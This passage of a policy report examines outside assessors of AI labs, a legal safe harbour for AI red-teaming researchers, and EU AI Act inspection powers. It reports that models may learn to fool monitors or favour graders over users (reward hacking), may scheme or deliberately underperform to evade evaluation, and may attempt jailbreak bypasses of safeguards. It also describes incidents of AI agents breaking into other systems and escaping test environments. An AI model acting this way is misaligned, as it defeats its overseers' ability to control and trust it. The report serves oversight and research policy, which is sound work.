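2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks don't bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

To check the first claim, Apollo can examine the code, the training data, the rewards and any reasoning the model wrote during training. Apollo and OpenAI have already found that models can increasingly favour what seems likely to score well with the grader over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. If a model could earn reward by fooling a monitor, that would be a reason to reject the claim, even if nobody had yet seen the model misbehave in use.

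The third claim is difficult to prove because Apollo can't read every session. Suppose it reads *n* randomly chosen sessions, finds no attempt at subversion and would have recognised any it saw. The highest rate *q* compatible with this at the 95 percent confidence level satisfies (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, so *q* is about 3/*n*. With 10,000 sessions, the rate could be as high as 0.03 percent, or 300 attempts in a million sessions. If Apollo would recognise only half of the attempts, the limit rises to about 600 in a million. The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because finding nothing is weak evidence if the reasoning would have been hard to detect.

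### What Apollo may see and publish

OpenAI limits Apollo's access to the agreed claims and to particular models and periods. It may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because the information might be unfavourable. These grounds are broad, and an outsider can't easily tell whether OpenAI has applied them fairly. But Apollo may report which questions it couldn't assess, so the public may find out if OpenAI withholds important data.

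OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects the conclusion and the reader's ability to judge it. Apollo calls these its "meta-transparency" rights. For example, it could report that it accepts the third claim but had to remove the number of sessions it read. Readers would then know that the published report doesn't show how strong the evidence is. METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose even that much after the summer pilot.

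The rules are strictest for information from conversations with employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for three days. If OpenAI attests to this, Apollo can publish it, and OpenAI is formally responsible for the statement. If OpenAI declines but Apollo finds a three-day gap in the monitoring records, Apollo can publish the gap as its own finding, subject to redaction. If OpenAI declines and the records are missing or Apollo can't access them, Apollo can report the refusal and its effect, but not what the engineer said.

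There is a reasonable case for the rule, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, and a formal statement from the company is better evidence than an anonymous remark. But to request an attestation, Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard, and OpenAI could often guess who said it because OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may interview. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, employees with something awkward to report may decide not to report it.

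Apollo has not announced when the pilot starts, according to UA.News. If it began on the day it was announced, its four months would end on 16 March 2027. If publication then took as long as it did for the summer pilot, the last report would appear on 27 May. OpenAI could have released two more models by then if it kept up its 2026 pace. The first of Apollo's two reports, on training incentives, may appear earlier. OpenAI can also act on what it learns during the pilot, and a finding about how it trains models could remain useful after a particular model is retired.

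### The dispute over "employee-like"

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. The published terms mention interviews only for Apollo and Transluce, which fits her count. However, OpenAI says assessors may also be offered discussions with researchers and engineers.

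Von Arx argues that interviews matter because employees point out what an assessor has overlooked. She also criticises the lack of access to Slack, the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use. Engineers may mention a failed test or a doubtful result there long before anyone writes a report about it. Giving assessors every message would expose personal and commercial matters unrelated to safety, but OpenAI could let them search selected technical channels.

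Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of an assessment team. It argues that a truly independent investigation would not let the company set different terms for each assessor. Some differences are reasonable, since Goodfire needs access to a model's internals and Transluce needs test documents. Limits on which employees an assessor can talk to are harder to justify, because the assessor often can't know at the start which engineer will have the answer.

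OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

The lack of standards helps explain why the four agreements differ, but not why they are narrower than Altman's promise, which he also made when there were no standards. Anthropic had also announced access close to that of its own risk team a month earlier, so broader terms were feasible at a comparable company. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the voluntary programme, but thinks Altman has not met his commitment. Korbak, writing after his dismissal, objects that the assessors are doing specific jobs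 rather than auditing with an employee's access.

Narrow assignments let readers know exactly what an assessor checked, as when Apollo reports on a stated claim about specified models. Apollo's own principles favour assessments built around such claims. But narrow assignments can miss important questions, because nobody can list them all in advance. An assessor limited to Anthropic's first three security incidents, for example, might never have learned of the fourth.

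### Who pays the assessors

METR runs on donations and takes no fee from either company. OpenAI has a standing offer to pay outside assessors, and the payment can also come as subsidised computing, according to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures. A small group could hardly test a frontier model at scale without that subsidy.

Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture probably earns too much elsewhere to depend on Anthropic, but a damaging report from Faculty could hurt Accenture's business promoting Anthropic's tools. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. To judge whether they can trust Faculty's reports, readers would need to know how much Accenture earns from the evaluations and from promoting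 Anthropic's tools.

Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful of the four assessors at OpenAI. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the company's models, and Mowshowitz considers this close to contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the two companies could negotiate again. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer without doing much to help outsiders check OpenAI's safety claims.

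Apollo has a different kind of conflict. It has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. That experience makes Apollo unusually qualified to look for subversion, but it may now have to assess models trained with methods it helped study. It could address this by letting someone outside the earlier projects review that part of its report.

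Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in exchange for privileged access, even if nobody says so explicitly. OpenAI calls the current agreements a first phase, so assessors who hope to join the next one have a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

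## The proposal for a legal safe harbour for AI researchers

The outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic work under agreements they negotiated with the company. Uninvited researchers have only the standard terms of service, which may forbid the test they want to run. In March 2024 a group of researchers asked AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue people or close their accounts for testing models in good faith.

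### One test and four threats

Suppose an academic wants to test whether a public chatbot discriminates between job applicants. She asks it thousands of times whether to interview someone, changing only the name on the application. With 5,000 queries for each of two groups, the standard error of the difference in approval rates is at most one percentage point. She also tries prompts meant to bypass the chatbot's safeguards, to see whether it will insult one of the groups.

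The company's usage policy restricts what customers may do with the model. Such policies generally ban prompts that bring out undesirable answers, even legal ones, according to Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so the company may close the customer's account or sue. The academic's interview questions look like ordinary use and probably break no rule, but her attempts to get past the safeguards probably do, because policies in 2024 commonly prohibited both bypassing safeguards and generating hate speech.

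Suspension is the most likely consequence. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and, most often, Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. They withhold most of the details to protect the people involved, and nobody counted the researchers who had no trouble, so the risk can't be calculated. They also say that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely. In the one case they describe, an artist found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Losing paid accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new ones.

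A suspension can also leave the study with too little data. If the company closes the academic's account after 400 queries, the standard error of the gap between the two groups could be as high as five percentage points, so even a ten-point gap would be hard to tell from chance.

A lawsuit is much less likely. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. Companies can sue under it and prosecutors can bring charges. But in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer had not exceeded his access when he misused a database he was entitled to search. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal district court concluded that academics who planned to create fake profiles on job sites to test for discrimination, against the sites' terms, would not be committing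 a crime under the Act.

Those rulings don't remove the risk. The Supreme Court left open whether breaking a limit written only in a contract or policy can make access unauthorised, and *Sandvig* is a single trial court's decision. The academic would also be in a weaker position if the company closed her account and she opened another under a different name, because the company would already have told her to stay out.

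The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. But its definition of that research covers tests for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and an AI model's unfair answer about a job applicant may not count as either.

Longpre and colleagues argue that the legal risks are real. Security researchers have faced threats under the Act, and OpenAI, when sued by the New York Times, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Neither example involves an AI company suing an academic over a test for bias, but the second suggests that a company may call research hacking when the findings are used against it.

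The fourth threat is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. A chatbot is a copyrighted program, and a company might argue that its safety filter is such a lock. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered research much like the academic's and concluded that section 1201 didn't appear to apply, which makes this the weakest of the four threats.

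Even an unlikely lawsuit can deter a researcher whose university would have to pay for the defence. Longpre and colleagues report that many researchers wait to see what happens to others before they start, and some choose milder tests, such as testing text instead of more provocative images. Much of the work focused on Meta's Llama models, because researchers can download them and don't risk losing an account. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people in the field, and they call it skewed. It probably understates the problem, since researchers who were deterred entirely did not take part.

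### What the 2024 proposal asks of each side

More than 350 people signed the open letter that accompanied the paper. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes its two requests. The signatories asked companies to give good-faith research legal protection, provided that it follows established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and to let independent reviewers handle researchers' applications, so that companies don't select their own evaluators.

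The paper turns these requests into model promises. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would:

- bring no legal action against researchers who keep its disclosure policy, including claims under section 1201
- treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act
- waive any terms of service that would forbid it
- make known that the work was in good faith if someone else sues

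The safe harbour offers less protection than the letter's wording suggests. The letter says it would "indemnify" research, which usually means covering a researcher's losses, but the model text doesn't commit companies to paying anyone's legal costs. A company also can't stop prosecutors from bringing charges. Some prompts, particularly for images or video, may produce material that is illegal regardless of the purpose. For such cases, Longpre and colleagues want government guidelines and, where necessary, protection in statute.

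The technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. The company would offer independent and timely review of research proposals and a transparent appeals process. It would reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalised, and it would not limit research because the results might hurt its interests. Its central promise is weaker than the legal one, because the company promises only to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise good-faith accounts. An automatic filter could therefore suspend a good-faith researcher without the company breaking its promise.

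In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, report vulnerabilities promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or harming its users. If a test exposed someone's personal data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. They would keep the details of a vulnerability confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The safe harbour depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In early 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. Longpre and colleagues consider removing such clauses the most important condition of a legal safe harbour, because a company that dislikes a finding could otherwise deny the researcher protection. They propose judging researchers afterwards by their conduct, in court if necessary, so that an artist would qualify on the same terms as a professor.

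A safe harbour would protect testing from the outside, but it would not open any of the company's records.

### What seven companies offered in 2024

Longpre and colleagues also compared the published policies of seven companies as they stood in early 2024.

| Company | Researcher access programme | Safe harbour | Gave users reasons for enforcement | Appeals process found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Security research and academic research on model safety | No | Yes |
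| Google | No | None listed | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Security research, at Anthropic's discretion | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Security research, at Meta's discretion | No | No |
| Cohere | Yes | At least partial | No | No |
| Inflection | No | None listed | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | No | None listed | No | Yes |

No company offered a safe harbour along with both reasons for suspensions and a way to appeal them. Companies' policies also did not reliably indicate how they behaved. Midjourney had an appeals process but the worst record of suspensions, and OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely.

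The access programmes gave some researchers subsidised credits or deeper access to released models. But companies often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and researchers had the strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped. A bug bounty, which pays people who report security flaws, would not have helped the academic much either, because biased answers are not usually security flaws.

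### What protection exists now

OpenAI's protection is the broadest on that list. In response to an early draft of the proposal, the company extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The academic could reasonably argue that a test for discrimination is safety research, though Longpre and colleagues found the scope ambiguous. An artist or journalist who ran the same test might not count as academic. On its security page, OpenAI invites good-faith reports of "vulnerabilities, bugs, or security flaws" and points to the bounty programme, but none of those terms clearly covers a difference in interview advice.

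The 2024 survey is a useful baseline for the other six companies, but not a reliable guide to their current terms. At that time, Anthropic's policy prohibited "adversarial testing" outside its narrow security exception. Its later agreement with METR does not protect anyone who works without an invitation. The survey listed a bug bounty for Google but no safe harbour. Meta could revoke a researcher's right to use even a downloadable model such as Llama 2. The survey did not include xAI.

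A newer safe harbour can be as narrow as the old ones. IBM (2025) protects good-faith research into a "security flaw or vulnerability", which is nearly the Justice Department's wording. The department requires researchers to avoid harming individuals or the public, and IBM also requires them to avoid harming IBM. This requirement concerns how someone carries out a test, so an embarrassing result shouldn't violate it, but a nervous researcher might worry that it would.

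HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, made the main attempt at a common text for AI. HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* explains that the text builds on a 2022 framework for traditional software, which many organisations had adopted. A company that adopts the new text authorises good-faith testing of its AI systems and offers legal protection for it. The academic would benefit only if the company behind her chatbot had adopted it.

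It is less certain that the text covers her subject. According to CyberScoop, it would protect work on AI safety and on unintended behaviour that can affect security. A chatbot that rejects applicants because of their names is behaving in an unintended way, but it is hard to see how that affects security.

HackerOne's older framework also doesn't settle who decides whether research was done in good faith. If a company and a researcher disagree, HackerOne says both should look to common best practice in security research, and that researchers should ask before they do anything borderline. Security specialists have had decades to agree on good practice, but researchers who test chatbots for bias or harmful advice have had only a few years. Longpre and colleagues found that these researchers disagreed even about whether to warn a company before publishing. An independent person who could rule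 on disputes about good faith would help them more than a reference to shared norms.

Companies can withdraw or rewrite voluntary promises. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a June 2024 policy memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, pointed out that Congress had encouraged bounties and protections for security research but not yet for AI safety research. The European Union's code of practice includes non-retaliation terms.

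### The request for a copyright exemption

Some researchers had meanwhile tried to remove one of the legal threats without waiting for the companies. Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201, and the Librarian of Congress adopts them on its recommendation. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would have let researchers circumvent access controls on generative AI models to study bias, and share their methods, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023).

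Supporters soon asked for the exemption to cover other harmful outputs too, such as sexual images and copied works. Two of the researchers behind the safe-harbour paper, Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre, joined an advocacy group in a meeting with the Office on 14 August 2024. Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records that they supported an exemption for research into whether AI is trustworthy, "not limited to security or safety".

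The request had support in government. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, supported one modelled on the existing exemption for security research. An association of app developers and a group of copyright owners opposed the request. The bodies behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs opposed it only where AI is part of such protection.

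The Librarian denied the exemption on 25 October 2024. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, gave the reasons in her recommendation, *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). She accepted that the research was important but found that the activities described to her didn't appear to involve section 1201. The obstacles came from the companies' terms of service and their control of their own platforms.

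The company can close the academic's account because it runs the service and she accepted its terms. An exemption from section 1201 would lift the ban on bypassing technical access controls, but it would not give her a right to an account. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* gives a second reason for refusing the exemption, which is that there was too little evidence that section 1201 had significantly deterred researchers. That is hard to reconcile with the fear that Longpre and colleagues describe, unless researchers mostly fear losing their accounts.

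The Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, attributed the disagreement with the telecommunications agency to their different roles. The agency looks at policy, she said, while the Office looks at what section 1201 authorizes it to do. On that narrower question, the Register seems to have been right, since an exemption would have left the main obstacles in place.

Some supporters even welcomed the reasoning. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls it good news because the Office clarified that common AI research techniques don't violate section 1201 on their own. Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, went further, saying that good-faith researchers can use those techniques "without fear of reprisal under DMCA" (quoted in Security Magazine; Alger, 2024). His claim is a little too confident, because the Register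 judged the conduct in one set of submissions, and a court could take a different view of another technique.

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun a new round. Petitions were due by 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the Office announced ten classes of proposed exemptions for public comment. Its overview, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, identifies repair as the subject of some classes but doesn't list the rest, so it doesn't show whether anyone has again asked for an exemption for AI research. The 28 October notice lists all ten.

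No existing exemption covers such research. The closest is the one for good-faith security research in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*. Four parties asked to renew it, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy. It will probably be renewed, because the Register intends to recommend renewing every exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Any new exemption would begin in October 2027, 14 months after the deadline for petitions. Companies replace frontier models much faster than that, so a researcher who wants to study a particular model can't rely on this procedure.

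### Would bad actors hide behind it?

A criminal who wants a chatbot's help with malware could claim to be a researcher. If a safe harbour stopped companies from acting when they suspected such a claim was false, it would protect the people that usage policies are meant to keep out.

Longpre and colleagues have a convincing reply about lawsuits. The protection would apply only to people who had followed its conditions and could justify what they did afterwards. A fraudster who used the model's answers against real victims would not qualify, so the law would deter such people as much as it does now.

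Protecting researchers from account suspension is harder than protecting them from legal action. A company can see a suspicious prompt but not its purpose, and by the time a reviewer has established the purpose, the user has the answer. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and propose two ways around it.

One option is to register researchers before they test models. A university, government body or non-profit would approve them and give them access through keys that identify the organisation, which would be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who study data from Meta's social networks. The paper suggests starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US programme that shares computing and other resources with researchers.

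Registration makes it harder to pose as a researcher, but it can bring back the favouritism it was meant to remove. The paper concedes that a company might accept only a few partners and leave out its critics. A university that is responsible for misuse may also reject the most provocative tests. The artist who tested Midjourney might have had no institution to approve him.

The other way is to review cases after an account is suspended. Anyone could begin testing, and the company could still suspend an account that looked dangerous. The researcher could then appeal under published criteria, ideally to someone independent, and get the account back if the work was in good faith. This is fairer to people who don't belong to an institution, but a criminal could use the model until the company noticed, as criminals can today.

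Whether researchers register beforehand or are reviewed afterwards should depend on what they are testing. Review afterwards is enough for an academic who asks a model to judge a few thousand imaginary job applicants, because little harm is done if the academic turns out to be a fraud. Someone who wants to find out whether a chatbot will explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous should register first, because one good answer could do lasting harm. Neither arrangement would oblige the company to switch off the model's safeguards, so an approved researcher would keep the account but might still get a refusal.

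### How each arrangement affects the timing

Suppose the academic can send 2,000 queries a day, so her 10,000 queries take five days. If her work is reviewed only afterwards, she can start on the day a model is released and have a result on the fifth day. But if the company suspends her on the second day and her appeal takes a month, the company may have changed the model by the time the appeal is decided. Longpre and colleagues note that rigorous work often needs continued access to an unchanged model. She might have to discard her first answers and start again, so an appeals process needs a deadline.

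If registration takes three weeks and a researcher has to apply separately for each study, she has a result on day 26. A year-long registration covering all of the company's models would avoid that delay at release and make a mistaken suspension less likely. The legal promise could also speed up checks, because fewer researchers would wait to see what happened to whoever went first.

The confidentiality rule could delay the researcher far longer than either kind of review. If the company treated discriminatory answers as a vulnerability and held her to the usual 90 days, she could not publish until day 95, and by then the company might already have replaced the model. A delay makes sense for a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, since anyone could copy it before the company fixed the fault. But an attacker could not use the difference between two groups' approval rates, and an employer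 who screens applicants with the chatbot would want to know it at once. A disclosure policy could let her publish the rates immediately and hold back only the prompts that got past the safeguards.

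## European Union rules on outside access to AI models

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, inspect a general-purpose AI model whether or not the company agrees. The Commission's AI Office has been able to use this power since 2 August 2026. Companies have more control over voluntary access, since they can withdraw a safe harbour or let an assessor's contract lapse. A separate Code of Practice, which companies may sign, covers the access they give to private evaluators.

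Before August 2026, the Commission depended on AI companies to offer it access to their models. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, in May 2026, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

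### The conditions for an inspection

The European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The Office may check whether a company complies with the Act, but only if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks across the EU, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. The second ground covers only models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement from the drafters of the Code's safety chapter, who assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

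Whichever ground applies, the AI Office must first consult a board of the member states. The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards. The Commission then sends a request for access, giving the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

A compliance check therefore begins with documents. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a company to hand over whatever is necessary to show that it meets its obligations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission probably could not demand the list of attempts behind an ordinary programming score, such as the invented 62 percent, because the Act focuses on risk. Its case would be much stronger if the score came from a test of hacking or of biological weapons knowledge.

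### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) specifies that access may include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its state while it runs. It may also include every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can set minimum speeds so that a slow connection doesn't spoil a test, and can make the company switch off logs that would show what the inspectors did.

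On paper, the regulation provides more access than any outside evaluator has negotiated. But it does not mention interviews with employees, which Apollo's assessment of OpenAI partly depends on.

The Commission can do the work itself or appoint independent experts. It may choose members of the scientific panel directly, select others after an open call, or hire them through a procurement procedure. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert had a contract with any such company during at least the previous 12 months. Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce all reached agreements with OpenAI in November 2026, so each would have an agreement to declare. The rule doesn't automatically disqualify them, but applying it strictly would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models.

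The appointed experts must keep business secrets confidential. Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation's results or to finish the evaluation by a given date. If the Commission brings a case, the company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the whole file, including other parties' confidential documents. Independent researchers do not have this right, so they would have to accept the Commission's results without being able to check them, much as they now do with METR's.

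A company that refuses access risks a fine. The maximum for breaches of these rules is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The 3 percent limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, and each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

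Those periods are far too long to affect a release, but the Commission can act faster if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and it finds an apparent infringement. It can then order interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case.

### The first four months

The Commission sent its first information requests in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about 10 companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 had received questions on copyright. The Commission put the total at more than 30 and described such requests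 as a step before any formal investigation, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

Virkkunen later confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about the incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The AI Office was still analysing the replies to its August requests.

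The Commission asked, among other things, how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. By then METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had been public for 72 days. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI invited METR to investigate and the Commission had no powers until three weeks after the attack. But the Commission can ask about matters that OpenAI excluded from METR's investigation, such as the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and it has asked both companies how they changed their safety practices afterwards. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also wants information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

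The Commission appears not to have used its power to inspect models so far. On 24 November, Uuk described it as gathering information and summarised an open letter urging it to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, fines. The signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding obligations rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results.

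The AI Office has limited capacity. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, who reports for Agence Europe. The Code's drafters had recommended 100 for the safety unit and 200 in total. They also complained that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on the companies' figures, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relays the German technology site Heise.

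### Models that are still in testing

It isn't settled whether any of this applies before a model's release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that it does. But the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for tests under real-world conditions. Some specialists therefore think it doesn't cover last summer's break-ins, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

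A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a middle position. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase, but that they become applicable if a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A company could challenge that reading in court. Even if the Commission won, it would have no ordinary way to inspect a model in the weeks before launch, when a finding is most useful, and could step in early only after something had gone wrong.

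### When the Code requires outside evaluators

Private evaluators can get access to models earlier under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to complete a full assessment of systemic risks before putting a model on the market. Lighter checks during development, such as automated tests, don't have to meet the same standard.

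Appendix 3.5 of the chapter also requires qualified independent outsiders to take part in the evaluation. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators if it shows that the new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, judged partly by benchmark scores. It also doesn't need them if it can't find a qualified evaluator, but it must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

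The "similarly safe" exception suits minor updates. A new flagship model that scores clearly higher than its predecessor on dangerous skills shouldn't qualify, because the exception allows only a negligible increase in those scores. But if the benchmark is faulty or the model underperforms on purpose, two models may look equally safe when they aren't, and the developer can then skip the outside evaluation that might have revealed the difference.

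The second exception depends on who counts as qualified. An evaluator needs technical skill, knowledge of the subject and good information security, but the chapter includes no test for any of these. In June 2026, eleven months after publication, the AI Office was still inviting experts to a workshop on qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission. Until the office settles these criteria, a company has some room to reject an applicant who is critical of it as unqualified.

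### "Adequate" access and 20 business days

Appendix 3 also describes the resources that evaluators should have, whether they work for the company or not.

| Resource | What the signatory should provide | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Adequate access, including, as appropriate, activations, gradients, raw output scores, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards | Which of these a particular test requires |
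| Information | Model specifications, relevant training data and past test results, as appropriate | Whether past results include transcripts and failed runs |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | Which evaluations may be shorter, and how many of the days must be spent on the final version |
| Computing | Enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats | Any amount |
| Staff | Enough people, with engineers to look for bugs and refusals | Any number |

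How much access the chapter requires depends largely on how "adequate" and "appropriate" are interpreted. For example, METR didn't report getting activations for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could say that the tests didn't need them, and nothing in the chapter clearly contradicts that. The three access levels described earlier are one attempt by researchers to make the wording more exact, but they aren't binding.

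Some vagueness is sensible, because different audits need different kinds of access. The number of days for testing is easier to fix in advance. Only one of the six test windows with known dates was long enough, but those models all came out before the Commission could enforce the rules. According to TVN24, the requests Virkkunen's office sent out in August included guidance on how companies should conduct external evaluations, and she said evaluators need enough time, but she didn't specify how many days.

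### After release

Measure 3.5 of the chapter covers research on models already on the market. It requires a signatory to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, that version's chains of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory may provide access through an API, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies. It must publish its criteria for choosing among applicants, and it must not train its models on evaluators' queries without their consent. The duty does not apply if the model counts as similarly safe.

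The measure also contains the strongest promise of protection in any of these arrangements. A signatory will take no legal or technical action against these evaluators because of their tests or what they publish. Closing an account would presumably count as technical action, so the promise goes further than the "reasonable efforts" that US researchers asked for in 2024. In return, evaluators must not:

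- deliberately disrupt the service
- deliberately misuse confidential user data
- use their access for anything that seriously endangers public safety
- use their findings to threaten the company or its users

Evaluators must also follow the company's disclosure procedure. The procedure must not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk. Thirty business days is six weeks, about half the 90 days that are usual in security research. An evaluator who tests a model for 20 business days from its release and then waits the full 30 can publish 70 days after the release, but OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol after 69 days.

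The promise covers only evaluators the company has accepted, and only their work on systemic risk. Every signatory must consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An academic who tests a chatbot for discrimination between job applicants would be protected only if the company had identified discrimination as a further systemic risk and had accepted her as an evaluator. An artist who finds copied images by accident would not be protected.

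### Who signed, and who can enforce it

The signatories include Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the Commission's list as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

Samwald and colleagues state in the chapter that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so signing it does not prove that a company obeys the law. A company that hasn't signed may show by other means that it meets the same obligations.

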